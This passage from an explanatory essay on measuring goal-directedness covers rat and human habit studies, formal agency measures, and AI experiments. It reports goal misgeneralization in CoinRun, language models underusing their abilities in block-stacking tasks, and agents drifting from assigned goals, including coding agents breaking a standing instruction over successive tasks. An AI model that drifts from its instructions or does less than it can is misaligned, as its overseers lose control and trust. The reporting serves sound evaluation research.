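| Predictions | Still good | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Predictions | Worthless | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When no pellets come, the system with stored values gradually stops pressing the lever, at the same rate whether pellets are good or worthless. Only the predicting system behaves differently in the two cases. If pellets do come, both systems respond to the difference, so the test can't distinguish them. Adams and Dickinson therefore needed to test without pellets and to include a control group.

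### What long training does to rats

Rats that pass the test after moderate training often fail it after much more training. They keep pressing for food they no longer want. Dickinson's explanation is that a well-practised rat presses so steadily that it rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it loses track of the connection between pressing and food.

Two other findings fit this explanation. Rats that can choose between two actions during training stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive practice. Nelson also found that long-trained rats were sensitive to the food's value if the size or schedule of the reward had changed. So the habit may last only while conditions are stable.

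But a rat can fail the test without having a habit. In a 1980 study by Adams, rats with only five days of training kept pressing for pellets that had been paired with illness. They pressed less once presses earned pellets again, so they had learned the aversion. Nelson suggests that five days may have been enough to form a habit. Blaisdell attributes the result to the procedure, because rats usually have to taste the devalued food again before they press less for it.

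Hunger works in a similar way. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then made them less hungry. This had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. A rat may have to learn that pellets are less appealing when it is less hungry. Until it does, it can press for the sake of the food and still fail the test, because it overestimates how much it will enjoy the food.

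### Why people are hard to turn into creatures of habit

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have found the effect of long training in people. Their participants pressed keys for M&Ms and corn chips, then ate one of these snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce habits by extra training, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment:

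| What people worked for | How it lost its worth | People | Training compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to either wrist | Experimenters disconnected one wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise in either ear | Experimenters removed one earphone | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Coins marked with symbols | A "stock market crash" made some coins cost points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
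| M&Ms and corn chips | People ate their fill of one | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| M&Ms and popcorn | People ate their fill of one | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

People adjusted when an outcome lost its worth in all five experiments. In the first experiment, they cut their responses by 74% on average for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. Extra training didn't reliably make people less sensitive to the loss in any of the experiments. The experiment with the noise came closest to showing this effect, but while people given 48 training trials differed from those given 4, people given 96 did not.

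Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which it took people 66 days on average, with a range from 18 to 254. They also describe a field experiment in which people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn in the cinema tended to eat it there even though it was stale. The habit made no such difference in a meeting room.

Later teams led by Eva Pool and by Rani Gera also found no effect of extra training on the snack task. But most of their participants, including those with one day of training, hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill. Both teams concluded that the task created habits so quickly that one day of training was enough.

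Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer the more mundane explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack because they could save it for later. Smokers in another experiment kept working for cigarettes after smoking as much as they wanted, presumably because they knew they would want more later.

To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced snacks with money. Their 107 students pressed keys for pictures of equally valuable diamonds and gold bars. A message then announced that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. Extra training again made no difference to how well the students adjusted. In a statistical analysis, 71 of the 107 clearly adjusted, including a larger share of those with long training (40 of 52) than of those with short training (31 of 55). Some students were classed as insensitive even though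 they never pressed for the devalued picture during the test, because they had pressed so little in training that they had almost nothing to cut.

People who still rated the devalued picture as pleasant tended to change their pressing less, and the earlier teams' data showed the same pattern. The correlations were modest, between 0.2 and 0.32, so weak devaluation probably isn't the only reason people kept pressing. It is still a good reason to check that someone has stopped liking the reward before calling their behaviour a habit.

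People may also form habits and then override them. In an experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, people learned to give a particular response to each of four signals, and the experimenters then changed two of the responses. People with four days of practice gave the old responses more often than people with a single session, but only when they had very little time to respond. The snack task sets no time limit, so people who have formed a habit can stop and think. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure to detect habits when testing the instrumental criterion.

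### Does the animal have to know what causes what?

To test the instrumental criterion, experimenters keep the food equally attractive but change what the action does. For example, they might deliver food only when the rat doesn't press. Under some conditions, rats then press far less, which suggests they have learned how pressing affects food delivery.

Other behaviour looks just as purposeful but fails tests for having a goal. Blaisdell describes rats that heard a tone before food arrived and learned to go to the food tray when it sounded, even though going there during the tone cancelled the food. Like Hershberger's chicks, they kept approaching food when doing so stopped them from getting it.

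Okasha thinks the instrumental criterion demands too much, and cites Peter Carruthers, Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff as critics who agree. An animal needs causal knowledge to reason "if I were to do this, I would get that", but it might act on something like a belief and a desire without reasoning that way. Okasha would count behaviour as goal-directed if it is so flexible, complex and apparently intelligent that no other kind of explanation is feasible.

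Dickinson can reply that the criterion is not so demanding, because rats meet it. The criterion also rules out a case that the goal criterion might allow, in which a rat approaches a tray because the tray reminds it of food, and stops when it no longer wants the food. The rat's approach depends on what the food is worth, but the rat isn't using approach as a means of getting the food. Okasha's alternative is also vague about what counts as intelligent behaviour, and the *Portia* spider's detours looked intelligent until experimenters found that they followed a simple rule.

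The critics may well be right that an animal can have a goal without meeting the instrumental criterion, but the criterion seems about right for a general goal. An agent that doesn't know which of its actions lead to food has no good way to choose a new action when the old one stops working.

### Wanting the food without finding a new way to it

An agent can pass the devaluation test and still have only one method. Suppose we give the one-route agent from the grid a record of what the food is worth, and it follows its route (right, down, right, down) only if the food is worth having. When the food becomes worthless, the agent stays where it is, so it passes. But when the food is worth having and someone blocks the centre square, it walks into the obstacle as before. Its behaviour depends on what the outcome is worth, but it can't reach the outcome by a method that nobody gave it.

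The same limit applies to Colwill and Rescorla's rats. They knew what the lever and the chain were for, but the experimenters had taught them to use both. To find out whether a rat would look for another way to get pellets, someone would have to jam the lever while the rat still wanted pellets.

A rat that fails the test may still have general goals. It might press a lever out of habit in a familiar box but search hard for food in an unfamiliar field. Failure is evidence only about one action in one place, after a certain amount of practice.

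### Testing a machine

Developers could run the same test on a trained program, with better controls than are possible with rats. For example, a game character might have learned to open a door for gems and pull a rope for coins, each worth one point. The developers could make two copies of it and, in a separate room, teach one that gems now lose points and the other that coins do. They would then switch off learning, return both copies to the door and the rope, and hide any prizes. If each copy avoids only the action that leads to its own devalued prize, its behaviour depends on what that action brings.

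The outcome in this test should be something in the program's world that its actions bring about and that it can detect, such as having a gem. The reward is a poor choice, even though developers use it to train the program, because the program couldn't detect a change in scoring made after learning was switched off. Its failure to adjust would mean no more than that of a rat that hasn't tasted the spoiled food. The developers should also check that the devaluation worked on each copy of the program, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend. They could put a gem at the character's feet and see whether the character leaves it there.

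For the language-model agent that buys cinema tickets, the outcome might be that its user has a seat for the film. Testers could put an email in the user's inbox from a friend saying she has already bought seats for them both. Telling the agent not to buy a ticket would be a bad test, because stopping would show only that it follows instructions. The testers would need to confirm that the agent had read the email, and to run the trial many times, since such agents don't always do the same thing twice.

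An agent could still pass by following a rule such as "don't buy a ticket if the user has one", so the testers should also make the ticket worthless for reasons nobody is likely to have prepared the agent for. For example, a message in the inbox from the user's sister might mention in passing that the cinema flooded this morning.

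## Measuring how well a goal explains a machine's behaviour

In each trial, the ticket-buying agent either stops when the ticket becomes worthless or carries on, so the trial gives only a yes-or-no result. Testers can learn more from a program by recording every action it takes over thousands of runs. Researchers have used such records to calculate how well a supposed goal explains a machine's behaviour. They usually start from Dennett's idea that we can attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do, but they disagree about which baseline those predictions must beat.

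### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare a goal-seeking explanation of behaviour with a mechanical one. A device reacts to its input by a rule, while an agent picks actions that serve a goal. The observer needs a record of what the system saw and did, a set of possible rules, a set of possible goals, and a model of the surroundings. The calculation then runs:

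1. Work out how probable each rule makes the recorded actions, and average over the rules. Call the result *d*.
2. Work out which actions would best serve each goal. Assume that an agent takes one of the best actions most of the time and sometimes errs, and average over the goals and error rates. Call the result *g*.
3. If agents and devices were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is *g* / (*g* + *d*).

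They tried this on a triangle moving around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The possible rules could use only the triangle's last move and what lay directly in front of it, which still allows 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, rules. The table gives the negative logarithms of *d* and *g*, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
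|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The blue balloon result is encouraging because it means that a clumsy agent can still count as an agent. The random walk result is less encouraging. Guessing that all four moves were equally likely at every step would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, a better score than either explanation gets. The method reports a 92% chance of a device because it compares only those two explanations, and both fit badly.

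The measure also can't distinguish a system that works out its moves from one that looks them up. Orseau and colleagues accept this. They say the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead is purely reactive, but that "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. By the same reasoning, Shah's lookup-table player would count as an agent at noughts and crosses.

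### If its actions had different effects

A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that any method that looks only at what a system actually does may mistake such a rock for an agent. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

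In one example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way three times out of four, the two probabilities would swap, and a mouse that wanted cheese should learn to choose left.

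The test turns this into a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. The graph also includes the mechanism behind each of these, namely the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. An experimenter looks for arrows between the mechanisms:

1. Change the ice or the usual place of the cheese, leave everything else alone, and repeat the game until the mouse has had time to learn. If its decision rule changes, draw an arrow from whatever changed to the decision rule.
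2. Make the cheese equally easy to get from every square, then change the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts, it cared about its position only as a means.
3. Restore the cheese, but make the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. Then change the usual place of the cheese. If the decision rule still changes, the mouse is not choosing for the sake of the cheese. A mouse that leaned by reflex towards the usual place would fail here.
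4. If the mouse adapts to the place of the cheese in step 1 and stops adapting in step 3, mark its choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal.

Hershberger's runway changed the effects of a chick's movements in much this way, and most of his chicks adapted poorly.

The test can correct mistakes about real designs. Researchers had proposed a recommendation system that would aim for clicks predicted by a model of its user, so that it would have no reason to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build such models from past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the system's recommendations. On their account, such a system influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way, although the original diagram didn't show it.

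Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right graph only on the assumption that the agent learns about every change, always responds in the best possible way, and never switches policy without a reason. These are strong assumptions, and real animals don't reliably meet any of them. The procedure can also merge a person and a helpful robot into one agent if they share a goal.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on whether it includes whatever made it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so it isn't an agent on its own. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process would adapt to a change but the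 finished policy would not. Language-model agents don't fit this division well, because even with fixed weights, one can read that a website has moved its booking button and act differently.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) asks whether an observer can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a situation that is only partly observable, and its outputs as good choices given those beliefs. It does not consider how the machine was created. This approach avoids deciding where the system ends, but it makes attributing goals less strict, since even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences its surroundings.

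### How much the goal improves on chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point to a further weakness in the causal-graph test. Someone has to decide which variables count as mechanisms, and the same mouse contains an agent if the modeller labels them and no agent if not. Their own measure needs no such labels, and it gives a score instead of a yes or no. It compares a supposed goal with pure chance:

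score = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(*a* | *o*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *a* is the action the agent took, *o* is what it could observe, and *n* is the number of options it had. The sum covers all its decisions, and E means the average over what the agent actually does. Each π′ is a prediction of how something with the supposed goal would behave. For every possible level of success at the goal, the tester finds the most random policy that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything else about the agent. The tester covers every level to allow for agents that are bad at achieving the goal. The score uses whichever prediction fits best.

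The score is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. An agent that acts at random scores 0, and so does one that can't affect the outcome. For a single choice between two options, the highest possible score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the tester doesn't know what the goal might be, the program can search through a class of goals for the one with the highest score.

To calculate the measure, the tester must be able to run other policies in the same surroundings, so a recording of the machine's behaviour is not enough. The calculation may also be impractical in complicated surroundings. Another problem is that a mouse that always runs away from cheese gets the same score for "get cheese" as a mouse that always runs to it. MacDermott and colleagues say adding a minus sign would fix this.

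### Food on the left or the right

Suppose food appears on the left or the right with equal chance, and an agent sees it and chooses a side. Agent A always goes right. Agent B goes to the food 90% of the time, whichever side it is on.

For the goal "get food", each prediction says that the agent goes to the food with some probability *p*. The prediction that fits B best has *p* = 0.9:

(0.9 × ln 0.9) + (0.1 × ln 0.1) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.33 + 0.69 ≈ 0.37

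A goes towards the food half the time, so the best prediction for A has *p* = 0.5. That is no better than chance, and A scores 0. For the goal "be on the right", the prediction that A always goes right fits perfectly, so A scores 0 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, and B scores 0. (The calculation agrees with the mouse that MacDermott and colleagues use as their own example, which goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.19.)

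These scores change if the food is more often on the right:

| Food is on the right | A, "get food" | A, "be on the right" | B, "get food" | B, "be on the right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 90% of the time | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Always | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

If the food is always on the right, both goals fit A equally well, and A appears more driven to get food than B. Even if the food is on the left one time in ten, A and B still tie on "get food". The score is meaningful only if the setting varies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the same idea to training. It calls a game level distinguishing if the level separates the true goal from a proxy that usually goes along with it. The danger is that a program trains mostly on levels that don't separate the two and then meets many that do.

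A's position follows from its action, so saying that A wants to be on the right may be another case of calling a policy a goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any agent with a fixed response to each situation can get the top score for a goal about its own actions, which is why they think it would be unhelpful to score a language model on the text it produces. They suggest leaving the agent's actions out of the candidate goals, but that doesn't rule out this goal, because "right" describes a place as well as a move. A better check, adapted from Kenton and colleagues, is to rewire A so that choosing right takes it left, and then give it time to learn. If A still chooses right, being on the right was not its goal.

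### Allowing for ability

Agent B's score has another possible explanation. B may want food as much as any animal could, but have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures mix up what a system is trying to do with what it is able to do. They compare its actual performance with the best that its abilities allow:

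goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best possible with its abilities − random)

If B can smell which side the food is on only 90% of the time, it scores (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1, which means it is making full use of its sense of smell. If it could smell the food perfectly and still did no better, it would score (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Everitt and colleagues estimate a system's abilities by testing it separately on each part of a task. They have done this with language models that build towers of blocks.

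This is an improvement for anyone who already knows what the goal is supposed to be, but it is less useful for finding out what the goal is. A system that does badly on every part of a task may lack the necessary abilities, or it may not be trying on the parts or the whole.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on the causal definition from Kenton and colleagues, but also requires, among other things, that a system can represent how its actions lead to outcomes. This requirement would exclude a system that adapts by blind trial and error, though the causal-graph test might count such a system as an agent.

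### In the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that none of this can make goal-directedness an objective property. They begin with cases that MacDermott's measure handles badly. If a mouse is looking for cheese in a grid that has none, every way of moving does equally well, so the measure can't distinguish searching from wandering. It also can't distinguish a stone that wants cheese from any other stone. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, we can't tell whether the mouse was trying to get there.

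The measure gives 0 in all these cases. Rajcic and Søgaard treat this as a fault, partly because 0 is also the highest score any agent could get in them. But MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures evidence of goal-directedness, and that an agent may be goal-directed even when there is no evidence of it. A grid without cheese is an unfair test of the mouse, and the remedy is to add some cheese.

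Their objection about the candidate goals is harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow. Each added detail makes a new goal, so the list has no natural end. As with the salmon, a tester can distinguish between two candidates at a time, but can't test a goal they haven't thought of.

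The choice of formal model also causes problems. Two mice competing for one piece of cheese each have to predict the other, and a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing. This mutual prediction creates a loop in the causal diagram. The standard calculation can't handle loops, and the methods that can soon become too slow to use as the number of choices grows. A tester could instead treat the second mouse as part of the environment. That is reasonable if the second mouse behaves the same way whatever the first one does, but otherwise the tester would miss the bluff.

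The observer's assumptions about agents can reverse the verdict between agent and device. In one trial by Orseau and colleagues, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Treating it as a device gave a score of 64.5. Treating it as an agent gave 92.1 if agents had to keep one goal throughout, but 30.3 if they could switch goals. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, calling their definition "relative" in the subtitle.

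Kenton and colleagues likewise accept that their conclusions depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, their test will identify the mouse's goal as being in a certain square. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that every judgement about agency depends on prior choices, such as where to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a fact about the observer's perspective, and looks instead for differences in how systems process information.

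Looking inside a machine may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than guessing. This is weak evidence about large models, because the networks were tiny and the classifiers used only raw weights, not the networks' activity. Still, it suggests that we should not expect to find a goal stored in one recognisable place.

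*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives what seems the best reply, that a measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidates. A car's speed is also relative, since we can measure it from the road or from another car, but people who agree on where to measure from get the same number. Similarly, once the goal is "get food" and the food appears equally often on each side, everyone who does the calculation gets 0 for A and 0.37 for B.

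The comparison with speed is limited because no rule converts a score based on one set of variables into a score based on another, whereas someone who knows a car's speed relative to the road can work out its speed relative to a moving lorry. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still describes the mathematical definition of goals and beliefs as pending. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using the measures as practical tools, if people state the assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. For a tester, that means publishing the variables and candidate goals with the score.

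### What a score for generality would need

These measures capture goal-directedness, not generality. An agent can get the highest possible score for a very narrow objective, as A does for being on the right. MacDermott and colleagues found that widening a goal usually lowers the score, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. Their agent had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff, and they enlarged the target from one square to two, three and four. Agents that played perfectly scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. When the program searched for the goal that best fit the agent's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal described it better.

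That experiment varied how many outcomes would do, which is only one kind of breadth. The three agents on the three by three grid show what happens with means and situations. Suppose each makes four moves, always choosing from four directions, and stays put if it hits an edge or an obstacle. There are 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences of moves, and 6 of them reach the food. An agent that always succeeds therefore scores ln(256/6) ≈ 3.75 for "reach the food", however it chooses its route. The scores separate the agents only when the grid changes:

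| Setting | One-route agent | Table agent | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Centre blocked | 0.01 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Agent and food in the other two corners | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.75 |

To score generality, a tester would first need settings in which the open-endedness test is fair. The tester can't just average the raw scores, because blocking the centre makes success rarer, which raises the score for success. Dividing each score by the highest possible in that setting solves this. The averages are then about 1/3 for the one-route agent, 2/3 for the table agent and 1 for the planner. The tester should also correct for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, so that an agent doesn't score lower because it is unable to carry out the alternative.

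These averages depend on which settings go into them. With only the first two, the table agent ties with the planner. If the tester adds a grid with a fourth column and puts the food at the far end of it, the table agent drops to about 1/2. A fair score would give more weight to settings that differ more from anything the agent was prepared for, but that requires a measure of how different two settings are. A good one is hard to find, as Gustafsson's measure of diversity showed. Until someone finds one, a tester can at least keep the settings secret from the agent's developers and report the score for each setting separately.

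## What AI agents do when the expected method fails

Changing a single setting can reveal that a program has learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on 100,000 levels. Only the coin gave a reward, which was 10, so the reward matched what the developers wanted. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

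When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal when its setting changes. An agent that dies or gets stuck in the new setting lacks ability, which is a different problem.

The agent could navigate flexibly even though it pursued the wrong target. Every level had its own layout, so the agent can't have stored a fixed sequence of moves like the one-route agent on the grid. But it learned nothing about the coin from this variety, because the coin's position never varied. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it.

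To find out what the agent was heading for, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back, but this one went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so two parts of the same small system had learned different substitutes for the coin.

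"Keep moving right" is close to being a policy rather than a goal. A level where the agent must first make a long detour left to get to the right would help show whether it has a goal of getting there or only a policy of moving right. The coin also had some influence on the agent, since the agent missed it somewhat less often than one that couldn't see it would have.

In another of their games, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so collecting every key made sense. When that ratio was reversed, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was carrying. The agent kept pursuing keys, which had been a means of opening chests,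 even when extra keys no longer helped.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. A fair test of open-endedness has a similar requirement.

### How rare the revealing levels can be

Goal misgeneralization won't always be prevented when 2% of training levels separate the true goal from an easier substitute. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports experiments with three maze games, including one in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, about 10% of levels had to separate the two goals to prevent misgeneralization in two of the games, while 1% was enough in the third.

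Training can miss the problem. Suppose finding the cheese scores 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 levels out of 100. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, so training that rewards a high average has almost nothing left to correct, even though the mouse may not care about cheese at all.

The proposed remedy uses regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the score the agent got. The mouse's regret is 0 on the 99 ordinary levels and 1 on the odd one. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and makes the mouse practise on them, so the mouse plays the odd level repeatedly until it learns to go for the cheese. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every version of this method worked when only 1% of levels separated the two goals.

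The method depends on knowing the best possible score. In the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it had to estimate that score from the agent's own results and did so badly. An adversary that only replays earlier levels also can't help if no revealing level ever turns up. The method also assumes that the reward is correct on unusual levels, which matters a great deal for the cheating discussed later.

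### A language model in a maze

People can tell a language-model agent its goal in words, so it doesn't have to work out from rewards what its developers want. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests how well one such agent, based on OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B, pursues the goal it is given. The model receives a text version of a grid and moves one square at a time towards a goal square.

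The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense mazes. The model chose a best possible move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It always did so on open floors, but only 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. So, unlike the CoinRun agent, the model wasn't relying on the goal being in a familiar direction.

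The researchers then added keys:

| Layout | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A door blocks the way and needs a key | 100% | 100% |
| A key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, a key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths, no key | 75.5% | n/a |

When there was a door, the model handled it perfectly, fetching the key and then going on to the goal. When there was no door, the key was useless, but 75% of the model's poor moves still took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The model and the agent that collected keys for chests both went after keys they had no use for, though probably for different reasons.

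An agent may take a wrong turn in a maze because its internal map is inaccurate rather than because its goal is weak. To investigate, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to reason, and trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify what was on each square from that activity. Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers had failed to identify a network's task from its raw weights, but activity was more informative. The better probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but it was poor at finding walls.

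They next worked out the best moves on the maps the probe had recovered. About 58% of the model's mistakes on the real grid would have been good moves on the recovered map, which suggests that many mistakes came from an imprecise picture of the maze. That figure is probably too high a measure of this effect, because with only four moves to choose from, some mistakes will be good moves on a wrong map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the recovered map did (about 87% versus 82.5%).

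Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. After the model had reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model had reasoned, the probe got all of the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% (0.25⁵) for guessing. The model apparently had some information about its path beyond the next step, but not a detailed plan.

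It is less clear whether the model uses this information, since a probe can find information that has little effect on which move the model chooses. The researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

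In these tests, the model handled more of the changes than the table agent could, because it found its way around grids without being given routes. But it always had the same four moves, so the tests couldn't show whether it would try another kind of action, such as digging under a door.

### Less effort on a larger task

An agent can also have the right goal and the ability to achieve it, yet not do its best. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 on tasks with three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error of about 10% of the block's height.

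Measuring again helps because the errors tend to cancel out. Averaging *n* measurements divides the typical error by √*n*. For a block 10 centimetres high, one measurement is typically off by about 1 centimetre, and the average of 16 by about a quarter of a centimetre.

Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build a tower than when it only had to report a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level that its measuring ability allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities across the tasks.

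Laziness is only one explanation. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly, and a model that balanced those goals against the height of a tower would behave in much the same way.

Everitt and colleagues also gave the models 15 blocks to stack and made the tower collapse at a certain height, after which a model could give up or start again. The models with higher goal-directedness scores mostly rebuilt more, apart from the Gemini models. This test measures persistence but is a poor measure of plasticity, because a model that rebuilds the tower in the same way does as well as one that tries to stop it falling. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, include both in their definition of "goal persistence" as pursuing a goal despite obstacles by adapting one's strategy.

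Repetition can also make an agent look more purposeful than it is. Some of the weaker models got stuck in loops and measured the same block over and over. An observer who only counted measurements would have mistaken this for diligence, but it was more like the repeated routine of Fabre's wasp.

### Drifting away from the goal

An agent that works for days has far more chances to stray from its goal than one that finishes in a few minutes. Researchers call this straying goal drift. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The stocks that served one goal didn't serve the other. The models then received news stories and emails that favoured the goal they hadn't been given but never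 ordered them to switch.

All four models drifted from their goal. On a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift), they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. They drifted much less when the instructions said that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal".

Newer models mostly resist this kind of pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation for 30 quarters with models that included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift in all of the stock-trading tests.

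Some of this drift is less serious than it sounds. Menon and colleagues calculate it as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (share in the right stocks − share in the wrong stocks)

In one version of the test, many of the newer models put all their new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Suppose 30% of the fund is in the right stocks and 70% in the wrong ones. The drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.7) = 0.7, even if the model has bought the right stocks every quarter since it took over. In a related test, GPT-5-mini consistently kept to its goal once the instructions specified that the budget included stocks the fund already held. It seems to have been unsure what would satisfy its goal, rather than committed to a different one.

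In other cases, agents seem to drift from their instructions more deliberately. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a standing instruction and twelve programming tasks in a row. In one experiment, the instruction was to favour speed over a security check, while the code contained comments in favour of security. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the instruction in all ten runs. It drifted much less when the instruction was to favour security and the comments were in favour of speed. If the model had only been forgetting its instructions over time, we would expect similar drift in both directions.

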